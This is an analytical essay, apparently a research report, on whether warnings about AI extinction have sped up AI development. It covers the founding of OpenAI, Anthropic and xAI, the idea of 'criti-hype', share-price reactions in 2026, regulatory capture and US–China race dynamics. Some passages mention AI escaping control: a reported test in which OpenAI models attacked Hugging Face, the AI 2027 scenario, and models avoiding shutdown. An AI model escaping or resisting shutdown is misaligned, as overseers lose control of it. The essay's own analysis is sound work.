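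OpenAI disputes Musk's motives. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk had left because he couldn't have total control and was suing to hobble a rival of xAI. Emails from 2017 do show a bitter struggle over control. But this doesn't show that his fear in 2015 was feigned, since someone who thinks AI could end the world has an unusually good reason to want to be in charge of it. Altman, writing about the founding almost nine years later, recalled a belief that AGI was possible and an ambition to make a mark on history. Ambition may explain why he and Musk responded to the danger by building AI rather than campaigning against it.

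OpenAI and DeepMind competed for researchers from the start. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole team. The next day, OpenAI added $100,000 to the $175,000 a year it had offered its founding researchers. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, overestimating competitors can lead a team to invest too little in safety. By December 2016, Musk suspected that making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake, because people there felt less urgency.

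The founders had also heard that their plan might backfire. Scott Alexander wrote an essay when OpenAI launched, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* page, comparing openness about AI to sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. Someone sent Musk the essay in January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing would help it recruit until then. Musk agreed. When he asked Nvidia's chief executive for a supercomputer that April, he described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

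In June 2015 Altman also had a "regulation letter" in mind, apparently a public call for rules on AI. He suggested delaying its release until the AI laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the full post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reprints, he said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

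Yudkowsky had been blaming Altman and his peers for the likely end of humanity when Altman credited him with helping to inspire OpenAI, and Smoking Robot interprets Altman's post as retaliation. Altman wants AGI built, so he meant the post partly as a compliment, and he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. For Yudkowsky, it was close to the worst thing anyone could say about his life's work. The post also suited OpenAI, because a critic who helped to inspire the company is easier to portray as an insider.

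Altman's post is decent evidence that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI's founders, but poor evidence of how much. Altman helped to start OpenAI, so he knows what influenced that decision, but he was recalling it more than seven years later, and his email of May 2015 mentions Google but not Yudkowsky. He was probably repeating what other people had told him about DeepMind's funding in 2010. Nobody could establish his claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else, which would rank Yudkowsky above the researchers who made neural networks work. The post also doesn't separate Yudkowsky's warnings from his older message that AGI was possible and would change everything.

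### Anthropic and xAI

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders have said they wanted more emphasis on safety as models grew. Musk says they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International. He is a poor witness, though, because he had left OpenAI three years before the split and has fought Altman in court. No record of the departure comparable to the 2015 emails seems to have become public.

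Anthropic's founders had worked on large language models at OpenAI. It is less clear whether public warnings drove them to leave. They knew people who took the warnings seriously, including Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, who is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. But they had also watched the models improve from close up, and might have become just as worried without Bostrom's book. Their remedy was to start a rival lab, as Altman had suggested in his 2015 email, though the rival was now OpenAI rather than Google.

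Musk incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter he signed came out, so the letter can't have been the cause. Reporters had learned by the end of February that he was recruiting a team to compete with OpenAI. He also had motives unrelated to extinction. He thought existing chatbots were too "woke", and in February he complained that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", according to Fortune (2023).

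The judge in Musk's lawsuit called it ironic that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks his lawyers described. Musk explained in the Economist interview that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI, so "you can just sort of be sad about it or join the club", as MyJoyOnline reports. Such fatalism will probably lead a voter to do nothing, but it led Musk, who could afford to start a company, to accelerate AI development.

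### Grading the links

A link in the table is strong if records from the time support it and no rival explanation accounts for them equally well. It is moderate if the evidence is good but another cause might have been enough to produce the outcome, and weak if the evidence is mostly later testimony or a rival explanation fits better.

| Link | Best evidence | Main rival explanation | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
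| Yudkowsky's introduction led to Thiel's investment in DeepMind (2010) | Press accounts of the meeting | Hassabis might have reached Thiel anyway | Moderate |
| Fear of AI was Thiel's reason for investing | Little beyond the company he kept | He liked contrarian bets | Weak |
| Bostrom's book increased Musk's and Altman's alarm (2014–15) | Their public praise of it at the time | Musk may have been worried since 2013 | Moderate |
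| Alarm led Musk and Altman to found OpenAI (2015) | Emails of May and November 2015 | Ambition and rivalry with Google | Strong |
| Anthropic grew out of OpenAI (2021) | The founders' previous jobs | None that is plausible | Strong |
| Public warnings led Anthropic's founders to leave | Later statements | Distrust of Altman, experience with the models | Weak |
| Warnings led Musk to found xAI (2023) | Later statements | His quarrel with OpenAI, commercial and political motives | Weak |

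These grades are about why people founded the companies. Whether the companies made AI arrive sooner is a separate question.

### What would have happened without the warnings

AI would have attracted plenty of money even if nobody had been afraid of it. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, trained on two video-game graphics cards, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google hired the group the next year and bought DeepMind in 2014, while the cost of computing kept falling. By February 2016, according to Brockman's emails, Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017.

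The warnings probably helped DeepMind at most by getting it funded earlier. Few investors would consider AGI in 2010, but by the end of 2012 Thiel thought it was too popular. His money may have put the company a couple of years ahead. That helped DeepMind survive until Google bought it, but the breakthrough of 2012 came from elsewhere.

OpenAI probably made a bigger difference, because it added a competitor with a different approach. According to the *Book review*, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged its work as brute force without intelligence. Around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with scale, and it fell behind for a while. If the leading laboratory doubted that very large models were the way to make progress, OpenAI may have made them arrive a year or more sooner. The speedup can't have been enormous, since Google already had a chatbot before ChatGPT came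 out and had held it back.

OpenAI may also have directly helped its rival, Google. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI couldn't reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google. He said OpenAI might be making things worse by continuing to publish its research, because Google could easily copy any advance.

The warnings could plausibly have sped up AI development by anywhere from almost nothing to a few years, mostly through OpenAI. Narrowing that range would require knowing what Google would have done without a rival.

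Starting the AI race two years earlier could matter even if the race was inevitable, because it would leave two years less for safety research. A common argument is that the race would have come anyway. Altman believed this in 2015 and Musk believes it now, but it is a convenient belief for people who decided to compete, because it makes their decision seem harmless.

Some people on AI safety forums remember everyone trying to avoid a race in the early 2010s, until OpenAI started one. Others object that "everyone" never included chip makers, the large technology companies or most academics, few of whom had heard of the problem. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one participant doubts that OpenAI did much harm to the spirit of cooperation, because it is unclear what would have happened without the company. This doubt seems fair, since Google had bought DeepMind nearly two years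 before OpenAI existed, and competitors were likely to challenge Google before long.

### Were worried founders better than the alternative?

The warnings may also have changed who led the development of AGI. Some forum members had expected AGI to come from a finance firm or a technology company that gave no thought to safety, and they regard DeepMind and OpenAI as a clear improvement.

Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" at OpenAI and proposed a safety board whose approval would also be needed to release anything dangerous. Emails published by OpenAI show that he also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. An ordinary start-up would be unlikely to plan such safeguards. But these were only plans, and the need for money soon put pressure on them. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1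 billion from Microsoft.

Worried founders also give politicians a reason to listen when they say that their own products might kill everyone. Without them, the industry's leaders might all have been reassuring the public. Sceptics reply that eminent researchers would have become alarmed anyway once they saw what the models could do. Hinton, who spent a decade at Google, is a good example. Sceptics add that the safety researchers who joined OpenAI could probably have worked at DeepMind instead.

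In a survey of safety experts cited by Transformer, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared AI companies to oil companies. If people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, you might think something was going wrong. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that the oil companies would have polluted less under other founders.

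Yudkowsky has said that OpenAI came out of a conference about the danger of AI, and has called the company "basically the worst possible way of doing anything", according to Quotewise. Markowitz's *Will AI save us or destroy us?* reports that on the day OpenAI launched, he concluded that humanity probably wasn't going to survive. He complains that the founders worried about secret elites getting AI when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it.

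The emails mostly support his account of what worried the founders. His account also carries some weight because it goes against his interests. He wants people to hear warnings, yet he admits that a meeting about the danger produced a new competitor. But he is as much a party to this quarrel as Altman, and his estimate of the damage depends on his belief that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. He is also judging what other people did with the warning, and he hasn't concluded that he should keep quiet. In February 2023 he began appearing on podcasts to tell a much larger audience not to build AI at all, according to TIME (2023).

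### A small and wealthy audience

Before then, Yudkowsky had written mainly for technical readers. According to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a community alert to the dangers of AGI and had succeeded. Much of the history above took place within that community and among the investors and executives around it.

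Thiel's and Musk's reactions are very weak evidence of how the public responds to a warning, because Thiel could fund a laboratory and Musk could start one, which an ordinary newspaper reader can't do. The founding stories also leave out people who reacted differently. Bostrom's book was a bestseller, but company histories mention only the few readers who went on to build AI, not those who took up safety research or did nothing.

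These histories also don't show that private warnings are safer than public ones. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in person, Musk discussed AI safety with Altman over dinner, and Altman proposed OpenAI in an email. Safety advocates had kept the discussion among insiders partly to avoid setting off a race, but those insiders were the people best able to start one.

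## Whether warnings work as advertising for AI companies

A warning can speed up AI development by persuading customers and investors to give more money to existing AI companies. Critics who suspect this often call the warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", according to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

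By Vinsel's definition, an outside critic who believes a company's boasts and panics about them is producing criti-hype, even if she earns nothing from it. Some commentators now use the word more narrowly. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that companies use to promote their own technology. Vinsel's definition doesn't include this accusation about motive.

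### Motive and effect

People who call warnings a sales pitch may mean that companies warn in order to sell, or that warnings increase sales and investment whatever the speaker intended. Only the second claim is about warnings backfiring. An executive who talks about extinction to impress customers might frighten them away instead. Coxon wrote that his fear was "not a marketing stunt", which answers the accusation about motive, but his post could still have increased sales or investment.

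A company's warnings accelerate AI only if they bring more money into development, or move money to developers who go faster or take less care. Even a proven rise in one company's sales wouldn't show this. Some customers may choose Anthropic over OpenAI because Anthropic's warnings make it look conscientious, which changes who gets the money but not how much customers spend.

### The case that warnings sell

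In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, three writers argued that warnings work as advertising, and none of their arguments requires the warnings to be insincere. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to list on the stock market at around a trillion dollars, and companies worth that much need an extraordinarily powerful product. He writes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

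Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. His main objection is that they misunderstand the technology. Researchers say a language model has a goal because this helps them predict its output, much as one might say a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Seymour thinks the extinction scenario mistakes this convenient description for a real cause inside the machine, one that could produce further goals such as avoiding being switched off. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he applies the same reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had connected its models to tools and loosened their restrictions for a test, so he thinks the programs did what their makers had set them up to do, and that the story of an escape made them look more powerful than they were.

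Warnings could attract or repel investors whether or not they are true, so whether Seymour is right about goals has little to do with whether warnings sell. He also includes OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. He says the claimed solution relied on earlier results by two mathematicians and had not been peer reviewed. But the announcement was an ordinary boast, which suggests that a company can make itself look powerful without warning customers that they might die.

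Philip Ball's complaint in Prospect is mainly about the authority given to people who build AI, rather than about sales. He argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth that very clever men are inventing things the rest of us can't understand, and that it now believes the myth itself. Interviewers therefore treat people who build AI as the best judges of its dangers, while critics such as Bender are put in what she calls the "sceptics box". On Ball's account, both boosters and doomers proclaim AI's awesome power. This could increase the companies' influence, but influencing television interviewers is very different from winning contracts.

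The academic paper *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) takes this argument further. It examines stories about AGI as a kind of fiction and holds that hype about extreme futures redirects resources, consolidates control and strengthens calls for unregulated progress.

### Replies about motive

Scott Alexander replied in October 2026 on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The exact share probably depends on the wording of the question, but many researchers with no commercial interest are evidently worried. Some have risked money to say so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although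 this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says he isn't worried, has a commercial interest himself, as he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Alexander's second argument is that Amodei, Altman and Musk gave the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped to get rival developers to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

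These are good arguments against the idea of a plot, but Serazio and Seymour don't allege one. A belief sincerely held in 2013 can help sell shares in 2026. The early statements also can't explain why an executive chooses to repeat them at a particular time, such as just before a stock market listing.

Alexander's remaining argument, that a plot to advertise AI through warnings would be incredibly dumb, does bear on whether the warnings work as advertising. If they lose companies money, they are not good marketing, and a cynic would have no good reason to issue them.

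The journalist Garrison Lovely is a critic of the AI industry whose Jacobin article *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) calls for taking on its concentrated power. In late 2024 he reviewed what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction, reasoning that they would bring it up constantly if it were good for business. Apart from Elon Musk, none of the serving leaders had said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI's arrival, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has profited from the boom as much as anybody, compared AI to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

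Lovely also noticed that Altman sounded more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In 2023 Altman said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence doesn't mention extinction. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. A reader suggested instead that Altman had used fear to win support for a young laboratory and dropped it once profit mattered more. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, and thought OpenAI had gained more from hype than any other company. But a simple version of this explanation doesn't fit 2026, when Altman warned about extinction again and called off that year's listing, citing safety.

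The companies' advertising suggests that their marketing departments don't think extinction appeals to consumers. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. In the adverts he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Mother Jones (2026) likewise describes campaigns in the style of an independent film that make AI seem cosy. Companies may still sell comfort to households and awesome power to investors, and the documents they show to prospective investors would be a better guide to this than their television adverts. Jones points out that a company would pay a lot for a tenth of the newspaper space these warnings get for free.

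### Warning labels and forbidden fruit

Warnings sometimes attract people to the thing they warn about. In *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, Bushman and Stack (1996) found that warning labels on violent television programmes increased interest in them rather than putting viewers off. Psychologists explain this by reactance, people's tendency to want something more when their freedom to have it seems restricted. Warnings from authoritative sources may have an especially strong effect, and researchers have suggested replacing them with labels that state the facts and leave the decision to the reader.

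The effect isn't universal. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt et al., 2012) summarises an overview which found that age ratings and content warnings made products more attractive to people aged 8 to 17, but suggested that they may put younger children off.

The experiments show that a warning can work as advertising, but they are a poor model of how companies buy AI. A violence label can attract viewers who want violence, whereas hardly anybody wants a chatbot because it might kill them. For the warning to appeal to a buyer, he would have to infer that such a dangerous system would also be good at his job. Extinction warnings are mostly calls to stop building AI, so they don't threaten customers' freedom to use what already exists. Developers told to pause are more likely to feel reactance. Watching a violent film also carries little risk, while a hospital or bank that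 buys an unreliable system may have to answer for the damage.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used an experiment to compare the effects of describing AI in human terms and warning about its dangers. The human terms had little or no immediate effect on readers' views about issues such as loss of control, jobs and safety testing. The warning had a substantial effect on those views, and its readers then used more human terms when they described AI. People who think of a program as a sort of person may well credit it with more ability, which might help sell it, but they may also trust it less. The questions did not cover whether readers would buy an AI product.

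### What investors did in September 2026

Share prices are a more direct measure, because investors who think a warning will make AI companies richer can buy their shares within minutes. The best-documented case is Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, which Altman and Musk had endorsed over the weekend. The figures below come from The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, Reporter.gr's *Ακάθεκτο το «τρένο» της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στη Wall Street* and International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*. The last column shows how prices would be expected to move if the essay had mainly advertised AI's power.

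| Shares | Movement on 14 September | Expected from an advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | Down by as much as 13.2% | Up |
| Philadelphia index of chip makers | Down 5.9% | Up |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Each up more than 2% | Up |
| Software companies such as Adobe and Workday | Up | Down |
| Cybersecurity companies | Up sharply | Up |

The software row is the most informative. Software companies had lost value earlier in the year because investors feared that AI would replace their products. Their shares rose after the essay, apparently because slower progress would give the companies more time. If the essay had convinced investors that AI was more powerful than they had thought, the shares should have fallen again.

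The share price gains of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta do not support the claim that warnings help sell AI, because investors were rewarding expected restraint, not acceleration. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors had begun to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. Chip makers depend on new orders, while customers such as these three would save money if the race slowed down.

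In CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, analysts said investors were reacting to the executives' comments. KC Rajkumar of Lynx Equities Strategies instead blamed rising interest rates and geopolitical tension, and found no cancelled chip orders, according to *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*. Interest rates probably contributed, but they don't easily explain why software stocks rose on the day chip stocks fell. The lack of cancellations a day or so later isn't surprising, since companies order chips long in advance.

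Amodei's essay was both a warning and a call to slow down, and investors seem to have cared mainly about the call. Coxon's post would be a better test of a warning alone, because it had been in the news for days without a comparable plan from the heads of the companies. But The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* dates the start of the market's swing to Amodei's essay, and the accounts of the sell-off don't mention Coxon's warning moving AI shares much in either direction.

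The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September, but by the end of the following week it had gained $3 trillion from its low. The Business Times attributes the recovery to excitement over Muse, Meta's personal assistant, and Meta's shares jumped 11% in a day. When the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that a good model could be cheap, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, about five times as much as after Amodei's essay. Products evidently move these shares more than warnings do, so a warning's effect over several weeks would be hard to separate from the effect of the next release.

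A warning can change at least two beliefs that affect an investor's decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thinks AI has a 20% chance of earning profits worth 100 to him, and that there is a 10% chance somebody will stop the companies from collecting them. His stake is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18. A warning then persuades him that AI is more powerful, which raises the first chance to 25%. If it also raises the chance of a stop to 30%, his stake is worth 17.5 and he sells a little. If it raises that chance only to 20%, his stake is worth 20 and he buys more. Warnings therefore work best as advertising to people who don't expect anyone to act on them. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of an investment data company, for example, told Reporter.gr that he expected no significant slowdown while China was racing, and that any fall in AI shares was a chance to buy.

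### Funding and customers since 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic had not listed their shares, so share prices can't show directly what happened to them. Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of about $350 billion in late 2025 and in OpenAI at about $730 billion in February 2026, according to *Tech-Aktien stürzen ab* (2026). These valuations are hard to interpret because both companies had issued warnings but had also released better models and found more customers.

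The wider AI boom is just as poor evidence for the claim that warnings help sell AI. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. But Nvidia kept growing during 2024 while public concern about extinction fell, so the boom evidently didn't depend on rising alarm.

Investors also have a simpler reason to fund AI. Cory Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), says AI companies promise employers that AI can do a worker's job, so the employer can fire the worker, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. This answers Serazio's question about what else investors could be paying for, because a system that replaces an accountant is worth a great deal of money whether or not its successor could destroy the world.

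There is less evidence about customers. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) places the pause letter on a timeline of news events that encouraged exaggerated language about AI after ChatGPT's launch. Universities were adopting AI at the same time, but a timeline can't show that the letter persuaded any of them to do so. Americans' weekly use of AI was already rising before the warnings of September 2026, so a further rise afterwards might just continue that trend.

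Anthropic is the most likely example of a company that gained customers by warning about AI risk. Katch, in *Capitalist Unrealism*, attributes its progress to users' satisfaction with Claude and to a successful brand as the ethical alternative, built largely on Amodei's dire warnings. He may be right about both, but Anthropic's sales figures can't separate their effects. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers could give purchasing managers the same product description and price, show half of them a warning by the company's chief executive, and ask them all to choose between suppliers. Adding the option of buying no AI would show whether the warning enlarged the market or just moved customers to Anthropic.

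### Regulatory capture

Warnings could also benefit AI companies through regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. A warning might frighten legislators into passing rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't, leaving the large companies with less competition. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%.

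After Amodei's essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic by making the case for stopping open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Jones is similarly suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. But the accusers often have interests too, since strict rules could hurt companies that give their models away and investors in smaller companies.

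The suspicion of regulatory capture is also hard to reconcile with the claim in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that hype strengthens calls for unregulated progress. A company that wants no rules and a company that wants rules that hurt its rivals need legislators to do opposite things. Each claim could be true of a different company, but for any one company, evidence for one claim is evidence against the other.

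The lobbying record so far is evidence against regulatory capture as the industry's general plan. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on AI developers, and the governor vetoed it. Companies using fear to obtain regulation would probably have welcomed the bill or tried to shape it to their advantage. Anthropic is a better candidate because it has since pushed American states to regulate AI faster. That is consistent with seeking capture, but also with wanting the rules it says are needed.

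The contents of a proposal reveal more than a company's support for it. A licence that every developer must buy would favour incumbents, whereas a duty that applies only to the most expensive models would fall mainly on incumbents. Regulatory capture would be fairly well established if a company's internal papers showed that it chose a rule because it would hurt rivals, legislators then passed the rule because of the company's warnings, and the company's market share grew more than it would have without the rule. Nobody seems to have produced such evidence about AI.

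Even if AI companies were proven to have captured their regulators, that might not make a catastrophe more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race to build AI and finds that it is usually safer with fewer teams, so a rule that unfairly protected three large companies might reduce the danger while raising prices and concentrating power. Capture would increase the danger if the companies used their influence to keep out stricter rules, for instance by offering voluntary inspections so that legislators saw no need for a law.

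## Warnings and competition between companies and states since 2023

Governments can put far more money and authority into AI than Musk and Altman could in 2015, so an acceleration effect would matter most if a warning persuaded a government to race. People often cite two older weapons cases as reasons to think this might happen.

### Two precedents

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had mostly drafted. They told Roosevelt that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. They asked him to help speed up American research. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which began with $6,000 for research. The United States committed to building a bomb only after British scientists reported in 1941 that one was feasible.

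Szilard and Einstein's letter helped to start a weapons programme, but it didn't backfire, because they wanted the work to go faster. They also wrote privately, and warned that Germany would get the bomb first. Building your own bomb is an understandable response to that danger, but if the danger is a machine that nobody can control, building your own AI does nothing to address it. The letter is therefore mainly a precedent for warnings that name a rival. Such warnings can be wrong about the rival. Germany never came close to a bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that.

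The second case is an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's ally and later successor. A Wall Street Journal reporter found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul in 2001. Zawahiri wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a small programme.

Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. The evidence for it is unusually good because Zawahiri was writing to a colleague and had no obvious reason to lie, though he may have exaggerated. Al-Qaeda could also have got a similar idea from the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda never carried out a successful biological attack, so Western alarm seems to have changed what it attempted more than what it achieved. Zawahiri also wanted to kill people, whereas a government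 that hears that AI could kill everyone, including its own citizens, has a reason to hold back.

### How danger became joined to rivalry

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the growing talk of an AI race as a risk in itself, separate from the risks of an actual race and of somebody winning it. People who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety and see other countries as threats, even if no one else is racing. They didn't claim that the competition was imaginary, since China had already announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Extinction warnings had reached few politicians by then, so they probably weren't the main source of the race talk.

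Later writers joined the danger of AI to the rivalry more tightly. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", which works like this:

1. AI systems take over most AI research. Progress speeds up, and even a small lead keeps growing.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles.
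3. The leader can then disarm its rivals cheaply, by force or by threat, and stop their AI programmes.

People who expect extinction largely agree with this account of how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. A politician who accepts everything in an extinction warning except the loss of control therefore has a strong reason to race. This is a specific mechanism for the perversity argument, and we can look for it in what officials say. We would expect an official who has made this mistake to talk about AI's power or about a rival, and to say little about losing control.

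In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing while taking the danger seriously. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of only months could be decisive. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a comfortable lead would give it room to slow down and work on safety. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in exchange for China accepting limits on the technology.

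In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would let itself be overtaken without starting a war. They also object that it assumes Washington would use its lead to improve safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned with human aims. The second objection seems more damaging, because the plan is safer than an ordinary race only if the leader slows down near the end, when the temptation to keep going would be greatest.

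There is little evidence that Aschenbrenner's essays changed what any government did. Ivanka Trump recommended them publicly in September 2024, but she held no office. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The timing is consistent with the essays having influenced the commission, but the Manhattan Project is a common comparison, and Altman had used it in his 2015 email to Musk. The commission's job is to study China, so it was likely to see AI as a contest with China anyway. It can only make recommendations, so even if a warning inspired this one, the recommendation alone put no extra money into AI.

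*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a better test because Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. In the story, China steals an advanced American model, and the two countries race until AI escapes human control. In an alternative ending, the Americans slow down. Vance discussed the scenario with Ross Douthat of the New York Times that May. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

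Vance had read the extinction warning in *AI 2027* and still responded by pointing to the rival, but he held similar views before it came out. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. *AI 2027* was published two months later, so at most it failed to change his views.

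### Is China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thought some of these actors believed it and others might be deliberately inflating the threat.

Rendall and colleagues agree with him. They point out that AI development has so far lacked the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China doesn't talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip export limits and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

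Americans clearly didn't invent China's wish to compete in AI, since much of the evidence for it comes from Chinese leaders' own words. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Wen Gao wrote in the People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

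These statements are about AI in general, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about superintelligence. A country can want the best factories, weapons and chips without believing that the first to build a superhuman machine will rule the world. The title of the official account of Xi's 2025 session emphasised self-reliance and practical applications, and at the session Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has made AGI the company's primary objective. That is harder to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, although it is a company's goal rather than a state programme.

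Abiri acknowledges that we mostly don't know what Chinese leaders say to each other in private. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Americans did most to spread the story of a race to superintelligence, but the public evidence can't rule out that China will join such a race. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, which would make the story a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind Merton described.

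Rendall and his co-authors think a race would expose the United States to three dangers: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or everybody could lose control of the technology. Their discussion of war suggests that warnings could backfire even without speeding up development. Countries have sometimes attacked a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. At present, leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, so they underestimate the danger of losing control but also have little reason to attack anyone over it. A warning that convinced them superintelligence was near could make such an attack more likely.

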